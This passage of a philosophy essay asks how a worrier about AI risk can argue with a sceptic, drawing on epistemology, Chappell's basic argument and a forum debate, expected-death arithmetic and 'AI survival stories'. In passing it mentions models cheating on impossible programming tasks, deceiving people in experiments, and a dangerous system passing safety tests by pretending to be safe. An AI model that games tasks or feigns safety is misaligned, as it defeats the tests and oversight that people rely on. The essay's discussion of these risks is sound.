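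Ruth could do something similar by giving an AI model an impossible programming task on her laptop while Tom watches. If it cheated, he could no longer say that researchers had invented that sort of behaviour. He might suspect her of choosing the task to get that result, so it would be better if he chose it himself.

Bronner sees two limits to his proposal. It clearly applies only to claims for which our senses can supply evidence. And although you can't ask whether a watch is true, you can ask why it is relevant, then why that answer is relevant, and so on without end. Tom would almost certainly do this. A model that cheats on a programming task is a long way from a catastrophe, and Ruth can't show Tom a future catastrophe as she could show him a watch. Most of the case for AI risk consists of reasons to think that what we see now is relevant to what may happen later.

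Two people who have no shared idea of a good reason cannot settle a dispute about relevance by further demonstration. Melchior (2024) argues that people cannot use argument to reach a general agreement about which arguments are rational, because they would already need that agreement to argue for it. In practice, speakers stop giving reasons when they reach something the listener already accepts. *Foundations for nothing and facts for free? (2011)* discusses the risk of choosing reasons this way. An obvious danger is that what the listener accepts is false, and the speaker wins agreement with a bad argument.

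### What the listener owes

Tom also has duties, including some about what he believes. Simion (2023) argues in *Resistance to evidence and the duty to believe* that you have a duty to believe something if you have sufficient evidence for it and nothing undermines that evidence. Resisting evidence means failing to take up evidence that you have and are in a position to use. In one of her examples, a detective finds the butler's bloody gloves, his fingerprints on the weapon and his written confession, but can't bring himself to believe that the butler, who is his friend, is a murderer. In another, Anna, an expert on the geography of Glasgow, tells George that the station is to the right. George doesn't believe her because he thinks women are not to be trusted.

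Simion thinks a mind malfunctions if it fails to take in easily available evidence, just as lungs malfunction if they fail to take in oxygen when there is plenty around. She contrasts lungs with a heart, which is still working properly as a heart if it pumps orange juice in a laboratory.

Simion says we should read the newspaper on the table in front of us, but we needn't look for the letter under the doormat, because it isn't easily available. Her three-year-old son can't work out from your car in the drive that you are at home, so the car is not evidence for him. But she judges people by what others of the same kind can do. George may be unable to believe a woman, but adults in general can, so he should. By this standard, Tom has no excuse for ignoring a clear published account of the Hugging Face break-in, though he has more of an excuse for ignoring a theoretical argument that only a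 specialist could follow.

Someone can also reject evidence for good reasons. In her later book *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion (2024) distinguishes unjustified resistance from justified rejection and points out that psychologists' studies often fail to do so. These studies find that people reject expert opinion when it conflicts with their politics. But people with different politics also tend to have different prior beliefs, which may be justified. If Tom has heard many plausible but false stories about dishonest AI researchers, he may be justified in rejecting what researchers tell him.

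If Tom picked up his suspicion for no good reason, he can't dismiss Ruth's evidence just because he had the suspicion before he met any researchers. Simion (2024), in *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence*, imagines two equally reliable people telling you opposite things. You should suspend judgement, even if you heard one of them first and had already formed a belief.

Simion does see something right in a sceptic who reasons consistently. If John breaks his neighbour's window, he has done something wrong, but he would do worse if he didn't then apologise. Similarly, if Tom wrongly believes that the researchers are liars, he would reason even worse if he also trusted their report.

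It is hard to show, however, that Tom is resisting evidence in Simion's sense. A person resists only if the evidence is sufficient, and Simion leaves open how much is sufficient, which is what Ruth and Tom disagree about. Ruth could more easily argue that Tom is resisting evidence that the risk is worth some precaution than evidence that disaster is coming.

Even if Tom is resisting evidence, Ruth may still owe him something. Simion's duty is only about what the hearer should believe, and she does not claim that a hearer who breaks it releases the speaker from her obligations. Suppose Anna shows George a map and he still walks the wrong way. She has done all that she owed him, but the same would be true if he had simply misread it. If he came back and asked whether the station was open on Sundays, his earlier mistake would be no reason to refuse to answer. If he had insulted her, she would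 have a better reason to refuse, but it would be separate from his mistake.

### Whom a justification is for

Philosophers who try to justify ethics often imagine presenting their case to an amoralist, someone to whom moral considerations mean nothing. Bernard Williams asked in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) whom such a justification is for, since the amoralist will probably not listen. He thought philosophers should ask what to say about the amoralist rather than to him. The people who can use a justification already live more or less ethically, and it can strengthen them and help them understand what they are doing.

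On this view, Ruth has been writing for the wrong reader. Her case could be worth making even if Tom never listened, because other people would.

But Williams could assume that his readers had some ethical life to strengthen. Ruth can't assume that people who worry about AI are right to worry, so she would do better to write for van Inwagen's agnostic.

Tom also differs from the amoralist because he cares what happens to people. He would be horrified by a catastrophe but doesn't believe one is likely. Williams thought that even a gangster who is fond of his mother is not wholly out of reach, because he already cares about someone other than himself, and Tom should be much easier to reach than the gangster.

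Williams asks who can use a justification, but someone who has no use for one may still be entitled to it, just as a bank customer who never reads his statements is still entitled to receive them.

### Whether refusing evidence forfeits the right to reasons

Ruth might argue that Tom has given up any right to further reasons. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. People in a discussion owe one another reasons because they are trying to find out together what is true.
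2. Someone who would not change their mind whatever the evidence is not trying to find out what is true.
3. So nobody owes that person reasons.

Rescorla's account of reasoned discourse gives the first premise some support. He describes reasoned discourse as the activity in which people assess claims by exchanging arguments and counter-arguments, and the duty to defend or withdraw a claim is one of its rules. Someone who refuses to follow that rule can hardly complain when others stop giving him arguments.

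The second premise is too strong. Someone who believes nothing you say can still notice a mistake in your arithmetic. If Tom finds a real flaw in the laboratory test, Ruth should address it however stubborn he is, because the flaw is equally serious whoever finds it. At most, his refusal frees her from repeating answers she has already given.

Ruth may also be wrong about Tom. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 out of every 100 people who dismiss AI risk are dogmatic sceptics and the other 95 are doubters. In one evening, all 5 dogmatic sceptics will reject everything Ruth says, and so will one in five of the doubters, or 19 people, because they are tired, distrust her sources or dislike being lectured. If Ruth concludes that all 24 are dogmatic, she will be wrong about nearly four in five of them.

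Tom can use the same argument against Ruth. He has heard her explain that a dangerous AI would pass its safety tests, and he may have decided that nothing would change her mind. If each of them may judge that the other is no longer owed reasons, neither will ever have to answer a hard question. People are also most likely to find an opponent dogmatic when they are losing the debate.

These mistakes are a good reason to apply the argument rarely and to reverse the verdict if Tom asks something new, but they don't show that nobody ever forfeits a claim to justification. Ruth rarely needs the argument anyway. Nobody owes another person unlimited conversation, so she can go home because it is late, without deciding what is wrong with Tom.

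The forfeiture argument is weakest when the speaker intends to act in a way that affects the listener. Suppose a council plans to build a road through a man's garden. He has thrown away all its letters and says no traffic survey could ever convince him. The council still owes him its reasons because of what it proposes to do to him, and his refusal to listen doesn't change that. It cannot publish them to everyone else and leave him out on the ground that he is unreasonable. He might also pass the reasons to a lawyer who finds an error in them, such as lorries counted twice.

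If Ruth campaigns for a law that would make AI companies pay for independent tests, and the law would raise the price of software Tom's business depends on, she owes him reasons in the same way. A company that wants to release a powerful AI system also owes Ruth reasons, because the release would expose her to whatever risk comes with it. The company can't justify withholding its evidence of safety by saying that no test would ever satisfy people like her.

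A duty of this kind requires giving reasons that the other person can examine and answering new objections to them. It can't require obtaining agreement, or the man with the garden could stop any road in the country by refusing to be convinced. Defenders of public justification set a standard between these two, asking for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Even that would not require Ruth to spend another evening repeating the same argument to Tom, but if she wants her law, she should send him the case for it in writing.

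## Answering sceptics from premises they accept

When Ruth writes to Tom, she could start from his beliefs instead of her own, which Pryor called the ambitious project. She finds something Tom accepts, shows him that her conclusion follows from it, and, if he still rejects the conclusion, sees which premise he gives up. The last step shows her where they disagree, which is useful even if she fails to persuade him.

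### Aristotle's refutation

The law of non-contradiction says that the same thing cannot both be so and not be so at the same time and in the same respect. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle discusses people who deny it. He cannot prove the law from something more certain, because he thinks nothing is more certain. He says that demanding a proof of everything shows "want of education", since the proofs would never end. But he thinks he can still refute an opponent, as long as the opponent is willing to say something.

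The opponent doesn't have to assert that anything is true. He only has to use a word that means something to himself and to other people. Suppose he says "man" and means a two-footed animal. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. "Man" means "two-footed animal".
2. So anything that is a man must be a two-footed animal.
3. If it must be one, it cannot fail to be one.
4. So the same thing cannot be a man and also, in that sense of the word, not be a man.

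If the opponent says "man" has several meanings, Aristotle gives each meaning its own word and starts again. If he says it has infinitely many, the word has no definite meaning and he hasn't said anything.

If Aristotle had begun with a claim of his own, the opponent could have accused him of begging the question. Instead, the opponent supplies the premise, that his words mean something, just by speaking. To take it back, he would have to say that his words mean nothing, including the words he used to deny the law of non-contradiction.

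This may show only that anyone who speaks has to rely on the law, not that the law is true. A determined opponent could also both accept and deny line 4, since he has no objection to contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* connects the passage with modern debates about what our beliefs commit us to.

Ruth can use the same method for a much smaller purpose. When Tom objects that the researchers rigged the laboratory test, he assumes that an honest test would have told us something. Ruth can ask him whether an honest test would count. If he says yes, they can discuss which tests are honest. If he says that no test would count, then the rigging was never his real reason and he should stop mentioning it. In either case, Ruth has used no premise of her own.

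### Reasoning from conjecture

Tom won't always state a useful premise, so Ruth may have to guess what he believes. The political philosopher John Rawls called this "reasoning from conjecture" in his 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. We argue from what we think other people's basic beliefs are, and try to show that those beliefs allow them to accept a reasonable political view. For example, an atheist might have a devout neighbour who wants the state to ban other religions. The atheist could suggest that, on the neighbour's own beliefs, God values only freely held faith, so forcing anyone is pointless.

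This can look insincere, because the atheist is offering a reason he doesn't believe. In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman answers that speakers deceive nobody if they make clear that they don't share the premises and honestly think the conclusion follows from them. An accountant who thinks a tax rule is foolish, for example, can still tell you honestly what you owe under it. Rawls had also required conjecture to be sincere and not manipulative.

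Suppose Tom believes that technology companies will say anything for money, and Ruth thinks better of them. She could say, "I think most of them mean well. But if you're right, you shouldn't believe a company that tests its own product and tells you it's safe. Wouldn't you want somebody else to check?" Tom could agree to independent testing for that reason and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

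Ruth would be manipulating Tom if she exaggerated the companies' dishonesty to win his support, or if she privately thought the inference was bad. She may also have guessed wrongly about what he believes, so it is safer to ask him. His support depends on his belief that the companies are dishonest, so if he later changes his mind, Ruth will have to find another reason or do without his support.

### Chappell's minimal argument

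Ruth can't make a separate set of guesses about everybody who dismisses AI risk, so it would help to have an argument whose premises nearly everyone already accepts. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to provide one. He wrote it for people who say that AI safety is not worth discussing at all. When other philosophers dismiss the risk, he says, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. In slightly shortened form, his argument is:

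1. Humanity will sooner or later develop artificial superintelligence. Nothing in principle prevents this, and we shouldn't assume that politics or society will. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 per cent chance within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards.
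3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a credible worry that people will gradually lose power to it.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of power. A 1 per cent chance, within a decade, of technology that we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.
5. So AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures.

In the third step of the method, Chappell asks anyone who disagrees which premise they reject. Their answers also distinguish the two kinds of critic he had trouble telling apart. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will reject one of the first three premises, while someone who thinks we should ignore it anyway will reject the fourth.

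The premises are less demanding than they may sound. The first mentions a technology that is coming "sooner or later", but the argument depends only on the 1 per cent. The conclusion doesn't specify what the precautions should be. However, the second premise gives no figure for the chance of catastrophe. Somebody might not feel confident of surviving whether that chance were 10 per cent or one in a thousand, and these would justify very different amounts of precaution.

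### An AI researcher's answer

Chappell posted the argument on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Within hours, an AI researcher who writes there as fergusq replied that he rejected the first premise. He said the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade should be put at far less than 1 per cent unless there is evidence to the contrary, and he saw little or none. He didn't count progress with language models as progress towards superintelligence, because he thought they lacked abilities that general intelligence needs, such as noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning to do it.

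Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts think it might come soon, than in other decades.

Fergusq replied that the progress was less impressive than it looked. Most of the ideas behind today's systems are old, and he counted only one major innovation in the past decade, the 2017 Transformer design. He also quoted Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine. Computing must have seemed to be moving very fast then, but nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another hundred years.

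Chappell said that Lovelace should have thought continued rapid progress more likely in her own time than in an ordinary decade, even if she was 99 per cent sure that it would soon stall. He suggested imagining a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He found it incredible to deny that our own period would be on it.

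He seems to think that if superintelligence arrives in one of about 100 such periods, and ours is one of them, then ours has roughly a 1 per cent chance. That follows only if all the periods are equally likely to be the last. Lovelace's period might well be on the list too, and it was nowhere near the last. If fergusq thinks we are still near the start of computer science, he can put our period on the list and still give it much less than 1 per cent.

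Minutes after Chappell suggested the list, David Mathers, who leaned towards his estimate, saw that the argument had stalled because one man found it incredible to deny the 1 per cent and the other didn't. Mathers wrote, "I don't know how I'd prove it to a skeptic". He could say that AI had improved a great deal in a short time, and that there didn't seem to be more than 20 jumps of that size left before general intelligence. But when he asked himself what evidence he had for the second claim, he couldn't find enough. He later added that he did have evidence, but that fergusq probably had most of it already, so there was little point in repeating it, and that someone who had never heard of AI would be easier to talk to.

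In response to Chappell's point about Lovelace, fergusq agreed that she should have allowed a credible chance of rapid progress. But he said superintelligence would be the most extreme progress imaginable, so it needed much stronger evidence. For him, the deciding question was whether current technology is relevant to superintelligence, and he thought it was not.

Unlike Tom, who refused to count anything as evidence, Fergusq gave reasons, made a concession and said what sort of progress would matter to him. His objection was about the systems of January 2026, so anyone who uses it later has to check whether new systems still lack the abilities he named.

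### What the researcher had to give up

Mathers tried again from a premise fergusq could hardly deny, that people make mistakes when they judge arguments. He argued that if other clever people disagree with you about a hard question, you should allow some probability that they are right. You can disagree with an expert and still move a little towards the expert's estimate. Fergusq said he opposed such appeals to authority and that people should judge the arguments themselves.

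The reply doesn't quite meet Mathers's point, since fergusq's judgement of the arguments might itself be wrong. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, had a better objection. She said that plenty of clever people believe in alien visitors, and that far more university professors believe in Hinduism than in the imminent arrival of general AI. She asked whether we should also give Hinduism more than a 1 per cent chance of being the correct account of the universe. Mathers answered that supernatural claims conflict with the scientific picture of the world, but advanced AI does not. He admitted that in less clear cases it is hard to say how much deference people deserve.

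"At least 1 per cent" also can't be the default for every idea that clever people take seriously. If 200 accounts of the next decade are mutually exclusive, they can't each have a 1 per cent chance, because the total would be 200 per cent. Ruth therefore needs particular reasons for giving AI at least 1 per cent.

Fergusq also said AI companies have a strong motive to claim that general AI is close, since OpenAI might go bankrupt if it failed to deliver. Mathers argued from this premise that if investors will get their money back only when general AI arrives, people with a great deal to lose must think it has a reasonable chance of arriving. The argument also requires that investors know what they are doing, which fergusq did not accept. He said that in his experience many of them don't understand the technology. He gave the example of Lovable, a Swedish company recently valued at $6.6 billion,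 whose product, he said, depends on another company's language model.

Mathers had not won the argument, but he had shown that fergusq could no longer dismiss the investment as meaningless. To keep his view, fergusq now had to believe that the investors were badly mistaken, and people can look for evidence about whether they were.

Fergusq also argued that even if the chance were 1 per cent, effective altruists should not fund AI safety, because governments and large companies already take the risk seriously and nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Whether such research is useful is a serious question, and Chappell said he didn't know enough about it to comment. But the attention from governments and companies is a reason for a donor to give elsewhere, not for society to do nothing, just as the existence of a fire brigade doesn't show that fires aren't worth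 fighting. Mathers, who gave his own money to animal welfare, likewise thought that society as a whole should spend something on the risk.

### Eight million deaths or eight hundred

Chappell's argument also needs a probability that superintelligence would kill everybody. If, for illustration, someone accepts his 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within the decade and puts that probability at 10 per cent, the combined chance is 0.1 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million expected deaths, or 800,000 a year. The sceptical forecasters gave a similar chance for the whole century, so someone can accept this figure without being an alarmist.

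Vasco Grilo, another commenter, put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. That figure covers extinction from any cause, so his figure for AI can't be higher. A risk of one in ten million gives 800 expected deaths over the decade, or 80 a year.

Now suppose a programme of safety tests would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk.

| | First person | Second person |
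|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| Expected deaths | 8 million | 800 |
| Expected deaths that the tests prevent | 800,000 | 80 |
| Cost for each death prevented | $12,500 | $125 million |

Most governments would gladly save lives at $12,500 each, and they already pay much more than that to make roads safer. So the first person can reach Ruth's conclusion from beliefs they already hold. The second person can agree with all of Ruth's values and every step of her reasoning and still think the money should go to road safety. Grilo strongly agreed that there should be some investigation and precaution, but he didn't think more of it was urgent.

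If Ruth wants to persuade the second person, she should ask about the estimate of one in ten million. Grilo said he knew of no evidence-based quantitative modelling that pointed to a higher figure. But the lack of a good model is no reason to choose one in ten million in particular. That estimate is so confident that someone who made ten million predictions with the same confidence should expect to be wrong about once.

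She could also put numbers on Mathers's point about human error. Suppose the second person grants a 1 per cent chance that their way of estimating the risk is badly wrong, and a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then at least 1 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or one in 100,000. That is 100 times the original estimate. It raises the expected deaths from 800 to 80,000 and lowers the cost of preventing each one to $1.25 million. To return to 800, they have to claim to be nearly certain of their method, or say that the risk would still be tiny if the method failed.

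They can fairly answer that the same reasoning makes almost any small probability larger. If you grant a 1 per cent chance that you are wrong about how the world works, ghosts become more probable too. So Ruth has to explain why 0.1 per cent is a sensible figure to fall back on for AI when it wouldn't be for ghosts, and she needs evidence about AI to do that.

### The objection to tiny probabilities

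Ruth might try to persuade the second person by also counting the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and there could be a great many of them. At one chance in ten million, the loss would have to be 80 trillion lives to match the first person's 8 million expected deaths. People who care about the distant future sometimes use even larger numbers.

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny chance of an AI catastrophe by trillions of future lives, and a story by Nick Bostrom shows why. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to come back the next day with something worth far more. Pascal thinks there is almost no chance of this, so the mugger raises his offer until even a minute chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands it over. His reasoning has obviously gone wrong,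 and critics say these arguments about AI go wrong in the same way.

Small risks can add up, which is a problem for the response that we should ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. A country that followed this rule while facing 10,000 separate dangers, each with a chance of just under one in a million, would ignore a total risk of nearly 1 per cent. People don't follow this rule in ordinary life. In the United States the chance of dying on a ten-mile drive is very roughly one in ten million, and most people still put on a seat belt.

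The seat belt is different from the mugger's offer because we have records of millions of crashes. We know roughly how large the risk is and that the belt reduces it. Pascal has no such information about the mugger, and the more the mugger promises, the less reason there is to believe him. So the problem seems to be less the size of the number than the lack of evidence for it. Philosophers have not agreed on a general rule for such cases.

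The objection is strong against anyone who argues that the stakes alone make AI risk worth acting on. It has much less force against Chappell's argument, because neither 1 per cent nor 0.1 per cent is a tiny probability. People insure their houses against less likely events. If Tom calls Ruth's argument a mugging, she can ask him what he thinks the probability is. If he says one in a thousand, the objection doesn't apply. If he says one in ten million, she should go back to arguing about the probability rather than appeal to the trillions at stake.

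Even if the risk of catastrophe isn't tiny, the chance that a single donation prevents one can be. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, a donation might reduce it by only a millionth of that, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who dislikes acting on such small chances could reasonably choose something else. A government that can require every company to test its systems might remove a much larger share of the risk, so it can't decline to act for the same reason.

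### Asking how humanity survives

So far Ruth has tried to show Tom how things could go wrong. She could instead ask him how he expects them to go right. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) recommends this approach. It starts with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here means causing extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Anyone who expects us to survive must think that one of the premises is false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen.

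| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI. | AI has improved quickly, and a lot of money and talent is going into improving it further. |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research. | Countries and companies are in a race, and each has reasons not to stop. |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us. | They may compete with us for resources and resist our control. |
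| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. | The safeguards would have to be nearly perfect for thousands of years. |

People can easily underestimate the difficulty with oversight. If the safeguards had only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 years would be about 63 per cent.

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues imagine that humanity's survival depends on up to four coin tosses. We survive as soon as one coin lands heads, and die only if all four land tails. The coins may be biased, since some stories are more plausible than others. Someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance, supposing that the earlier ones have failed, gets a risk of 6.25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The risk is about 66 per cent if each story has a 10 per cent chance, and one in 10,000 if each has a 90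 per cent chance.

The optimist's estimate of the risk is thus 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each story. (Their estimates of the chance of survival differ only by a factor of about three, although the paper describes the larger difference as one in the chance of survival.) This may help explain why sensible people disagree so widely about the risk.

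The paper concludes that the risk is significant, at least 5 per cent. If you think there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the two plateaus will save us, that leaves a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5 per cent, you must be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would work.

### Tom's survival story

The stories are useful to Ruth even without the arithmetic, because three of them give Tom a reason to support some precaution. If he says that we would just switch a dangerous AI off, he is relying on oversight, so he should want good ways of detecting danger and a switch that works. If he is relying on alignment, he should want research into how to give AI systems the right goals. If he says that governments would ban AI once it became dangerous, he needs somebody to notice the danger and convince them. Only a technical plateau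 would require little work from anyone. Tom could reply that people will do all this without Ruth's encouragement, but then he is counting on people like her to do it.

Tom's survival story also has to fit with his other claims. Cappelen and colleagues think one of the likelier routes to a ban is a serious accident, as when the Hindenburg disaster ended the age of the airship. But they warn that people will be tempted to blame an accident on human error, which would make a ban less likely. Tom has already said he would blame a disaster on the builders. If most people would say the same, he can't also expect a disaster to make them ban AI. He has to give up one of the two claims or choose another story.

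Fergusq would choose the technical plateau, at least for the next decade, but Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years. Fergusq could be very confident about ten years and much less so about a thousand. Someone who accepts a 5 per cent risk over thousands of years can still deny that anything is urgent, so Ruth should say which period she means before she quotes a figure.

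### Whether the question is fair

Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who must now explain how humanity will survive. Tom may feel tricked. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who likes the approach, describes it as starting from the assumption that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. Tom never granted that assumption, and he wouldn't have to explain how he planned to survive a new bakery unless he had some reason to think it was dangerous.

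The philosopher Leonard Dung takes the fairer view that neither side's position should be the default. It is hard to argue convincingly either that AI will destroy us or that we will survive it, so neither side should be confident until it has strong arguments. On this view, Ruth may ask Tom for his survival story as long as she is ready to explain how she thinks the disaster would happen.

Dung also points out that the four stories may not cover every way people could survive. For example, many powerful AI systems with bad goals might each prevent the others from taking over, and people might survive even though they weren't overseeing them. Since every missing story is another chance of survival, the method gives an upper bound on the risk. Arguments that describe particular disasters give a lower bound, because they may miss other disasters. Dung suggests using both kinds of argument.

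This gives Ruth a way to check whether Tom's beliefs are consistent. Suppose he gives one particular disaster a 3 per cent chance, then goes through the survival stories and concludes that the total risk is 1 per cent. The total includes the risk of that disaster, so the figures can't both be right and Tom has to change one of them, though Ruth hasn't told him which.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point in principle and are happy to add a fifth story, but they doubt that it makes much difference. When you work out whether a friend will come to your party, they argue, you think of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on your list. But we know from experience why people miss parties, and we have no experience of surviving the arrival of extremely powerful AI. The point also matters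 more to their conclusion than they suggest. They claim that the risk is "at least 5 per cent", and a fifth story with a 50 per cent chance would reduce their estimate from 6.25 per cent to about 3.1.

Some critics have responded by defending a particular story. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as countries with conflicting goals mostly don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries hold back partly because their rivals could damage them, and that we might be unable to deter an AI far more powerful than we are. This discussion is much better than the one Ruth has had with Tom, because each side has made a claim the other can examine.

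### Someone who grants nothing

All these methods work only if the other person grants something. Aristotle says that it is absurd to reason with an opponent who will say nothing, and that such a person is no better than a vegetable. An opponent who asserts nothing has made no claim that needs an answer.

Aristotle also argues from what people do. He asks why a man who claims to make no distinction between true and false walks to Megara when he thinks he should, and doesn't walk into a well. Ruth could similarly point out that Tom has a smoke alarm, so he must think some unlikely disasters are worth preparing for. He can answer that fires happen and AI catastrophes don't. She then knows what difference he sees, and can ask about other disasters that people prepare for before the first one happens.

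Tom could also give up each premise as soon as Ruth uses it. He could say that honest tests wouldn't count either, that he no longer cares whether companies lie, and that he has no idea how humanity will survive and doesn't need one. He would lose objections he used to rely on, but nothing forces him to care about that.

Aristotle was in a better position than Ruth because his opponent had to use meaningful words to state a denial. Tom can deny AI risk in clear English, but speaking requires no belief about AI, so if he grants nothing relevant, Ruth has no premise from which to answer him.

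## Setting sceptics aside

If Tom grants nothing, Ruth can keep her beliefs and stop trying to answer him. But Tom also keeps his beliefs without answering her, so she needs some reason to think she is better placed than he is. Philosophers who discuss this often start with a lecture in which G. E. Moore held up his hands.

### Moore's proof

In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) claimed that he could prove that things exist outside our minds. He held up one hand and said, "Here is one hand", then held up the other and said, "and here is another". He concluded that since two hands existed, external things existed. He doubted that anyone could give a better proof of anything.

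Moore set three conditions for a proof. The premises must differ from the conclusion, the speaker must know the premises are true, and the conclusion must follow from them. He thought his proof met all three, and he compared it to proving to a doubter that a page contains three misprints by pointing to each one.

Moore knew that many philosophers would be dissatisfied unless he proved that he had a hand, and he didn't think he could. He would have to prove that he wasn't dreaming, and although he had conclusive evidence that he was awake, he couldn't say what all of it was. But he insisted, "I can know things, which I cannot prove". Anyone who suspected that one of his hands was artificial could come up and examine it. He had nothing similar to offer someone who doubted all such examinations, but he thought he still knew that he had hands.

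Doulas, in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, draws on new archival evidence to argue that Moore was addressing a kind of idealism, the view that only minds and their ideas exist, rather than radical scepticism. That makes the proof look less odd, because a counterexample is a reasonable answer to someone who says there are no material things. But most later philosophers have asked how well the proof works against a sceptic, and Ruth needs to know that too.

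### Pryor's dogmatism

Moore said that he knew about his hands without being able to prove it, but he didn't explain how. Pryor tries to. He first sets out the sceptic's case, which for justified belief goes roughly like this:

1. Seeing a hand justifies you in believing that it is there only if you already have an independent reason to believe that no evil demon is deceiving your senses.
2. Any reason you have to believe that no demon is deceiving you rests partly on things you have perceived, so it isn't independent.
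3. So seeing a hand does not justify you in believing that it is there.

Pryor grants the second line and rejects the first. He says that when you seem to see a hand, the experience itself gives you justification for believing there is one, as long as you have no evidence that something is wrong. You don't have to rule out demons beforehand or have an argument that doesn't beg the question.

Pryor calls this view "dogmatism", which is confusing because his dogmatist differs from a dogmatic sceptic. On Pryor's view, you can lose the justification that experience gives you. If the words "You are a brain in a vat" scrolled across the bottom of your vision, you would need to deal with them before you trusted your eyes again, whereas a dogmatic sceptic would ignore them. Pryor also says that his argument for the theory is not dogmatic, since he starts from what seems natural to say about perception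 and would give it up if he met a good enough objection.

The theory applies only to simple beliefs that experience alone can justify, such as that there is a light ahead. If you see that your fuel gauge reads "E" and think you are out of petrol, your justification rests partly on what you know about cars and gauges, however quickly the thought comes. Similarly, you see that there is a policeman ahead by seeing a figure in a blue coat and knowing how policemen dress. Almost everything people say about AI is even further from experience than the belief about the policeman.

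### What is wrong with the proof

Even people who agree that Moore knew he had hands tend to think something is wrong with his proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* explains why the fault is hard to find. The premise seems well justified, the conclusion follows from it, and Moore did not use the conclusion as a premise.

In later work that Simion discusses, Pryor answers that the reasoning is good but no use against a doubter. Moore may reason from his hands to an external world, but a sceptic who already distrusts his senses can't rationally follow him, because believing in the hands would conflict with his doubts. On this view, an argument can justify its conclusion without being able to remove anyone's doubts about it.

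Wright, in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, thinks the proof presupposes its conclusion. Whether a bright light outside your bedroom window is evidence of the moon or of a car's headlight depends on what you know about the phase of the moon and the position of your room. Similarly, he says, seeing a hand is evidence of a hand only if you are already entitled to take for granted that there is a material world and that your senses are a fair guide to it. The proof therefore gives you no new reason to believe in that world. Wright doesn't conclude that the sceptic is right, because he thinks we may be entitled to take the world for granted without evidence.

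A simple calculation supports Wright, at least in the encyclopedia's example of a father and son at the zoo. Bobby sees what looks like a zebra, and his son asks how he knows it isn't a cleverly disguised mule. Bobby replies that it is a zebra, so it can't be a disguised mule. Suppose, with invented figures, that before he looked into the pen he gave a 98 per cent chance to a zebra, 1 per cent to a disguised mule and 1 per cent to an ostrich. Seeing stripes rules out the ostrich, which raises the chance of a zebra to about 98.99 per cent and the chance of a disguised mule to about 1.01 per cent. So his confidence that it isn't a mule must have come from what he already believed about zoos, not from seeing the stripes.

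According to *Closure, Warrant Transmission, and Defeat* (Simion 2022), Timothy Williamson thinks that there is nothing wrong with the proof, either as reasoning or as a move in a debate, and that the fault is in the sceptic. He compares our ability to get rid of bad beliefs to an immune system, since it sometimes attacks good beliefs too.

Simion criticises both Pryor and Williamson. Pryor accepts that the sceptic's doubts are unjustified, and Simion doesn't see how unjustified doubts could make it wrong for the sceptic to accept a good argument, just as wanting very badly to steal a purse doesn't make it permissible to steal one. The doubts do conflict with Moore's conclusion, but the sceptic can resolve the conflict by giving up the doubts. Simion is closer to Williamson, since she also thinks that Moore's proof has no flaw and that the sceptic's mind is malfunctioning. But she says that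 Williamson's account makes the sceptic look no better than a wishful thinker, when most of us feel that the sceptic is being reasonable in some way. She explains this feeling by saying that the sceptic at least reasons consistently from his mistake.

For Ruth, it matters most whether Wright is correct. If one of her arguments has only the weakness Pryor describes, she can still rely on it herself. If it has the weakness Wright describes, it doesn't support her own view either, and such arguments are easy to find on both sides. Tom might say that a system has passed its tests, so it is safe, so it isn't a dangerous system pretending to be safe. But in the earlier example, repeatedly passing tests raised the chance that the system was a skilled pretender from 10 per cent to 11.1 per cent. Ruth might say that an experiment has shown a model deceiving people, so the researchers can't have rigged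 it. But the result is evidence about the model only if we already have some other reason to think that nobody rigged the experiment.
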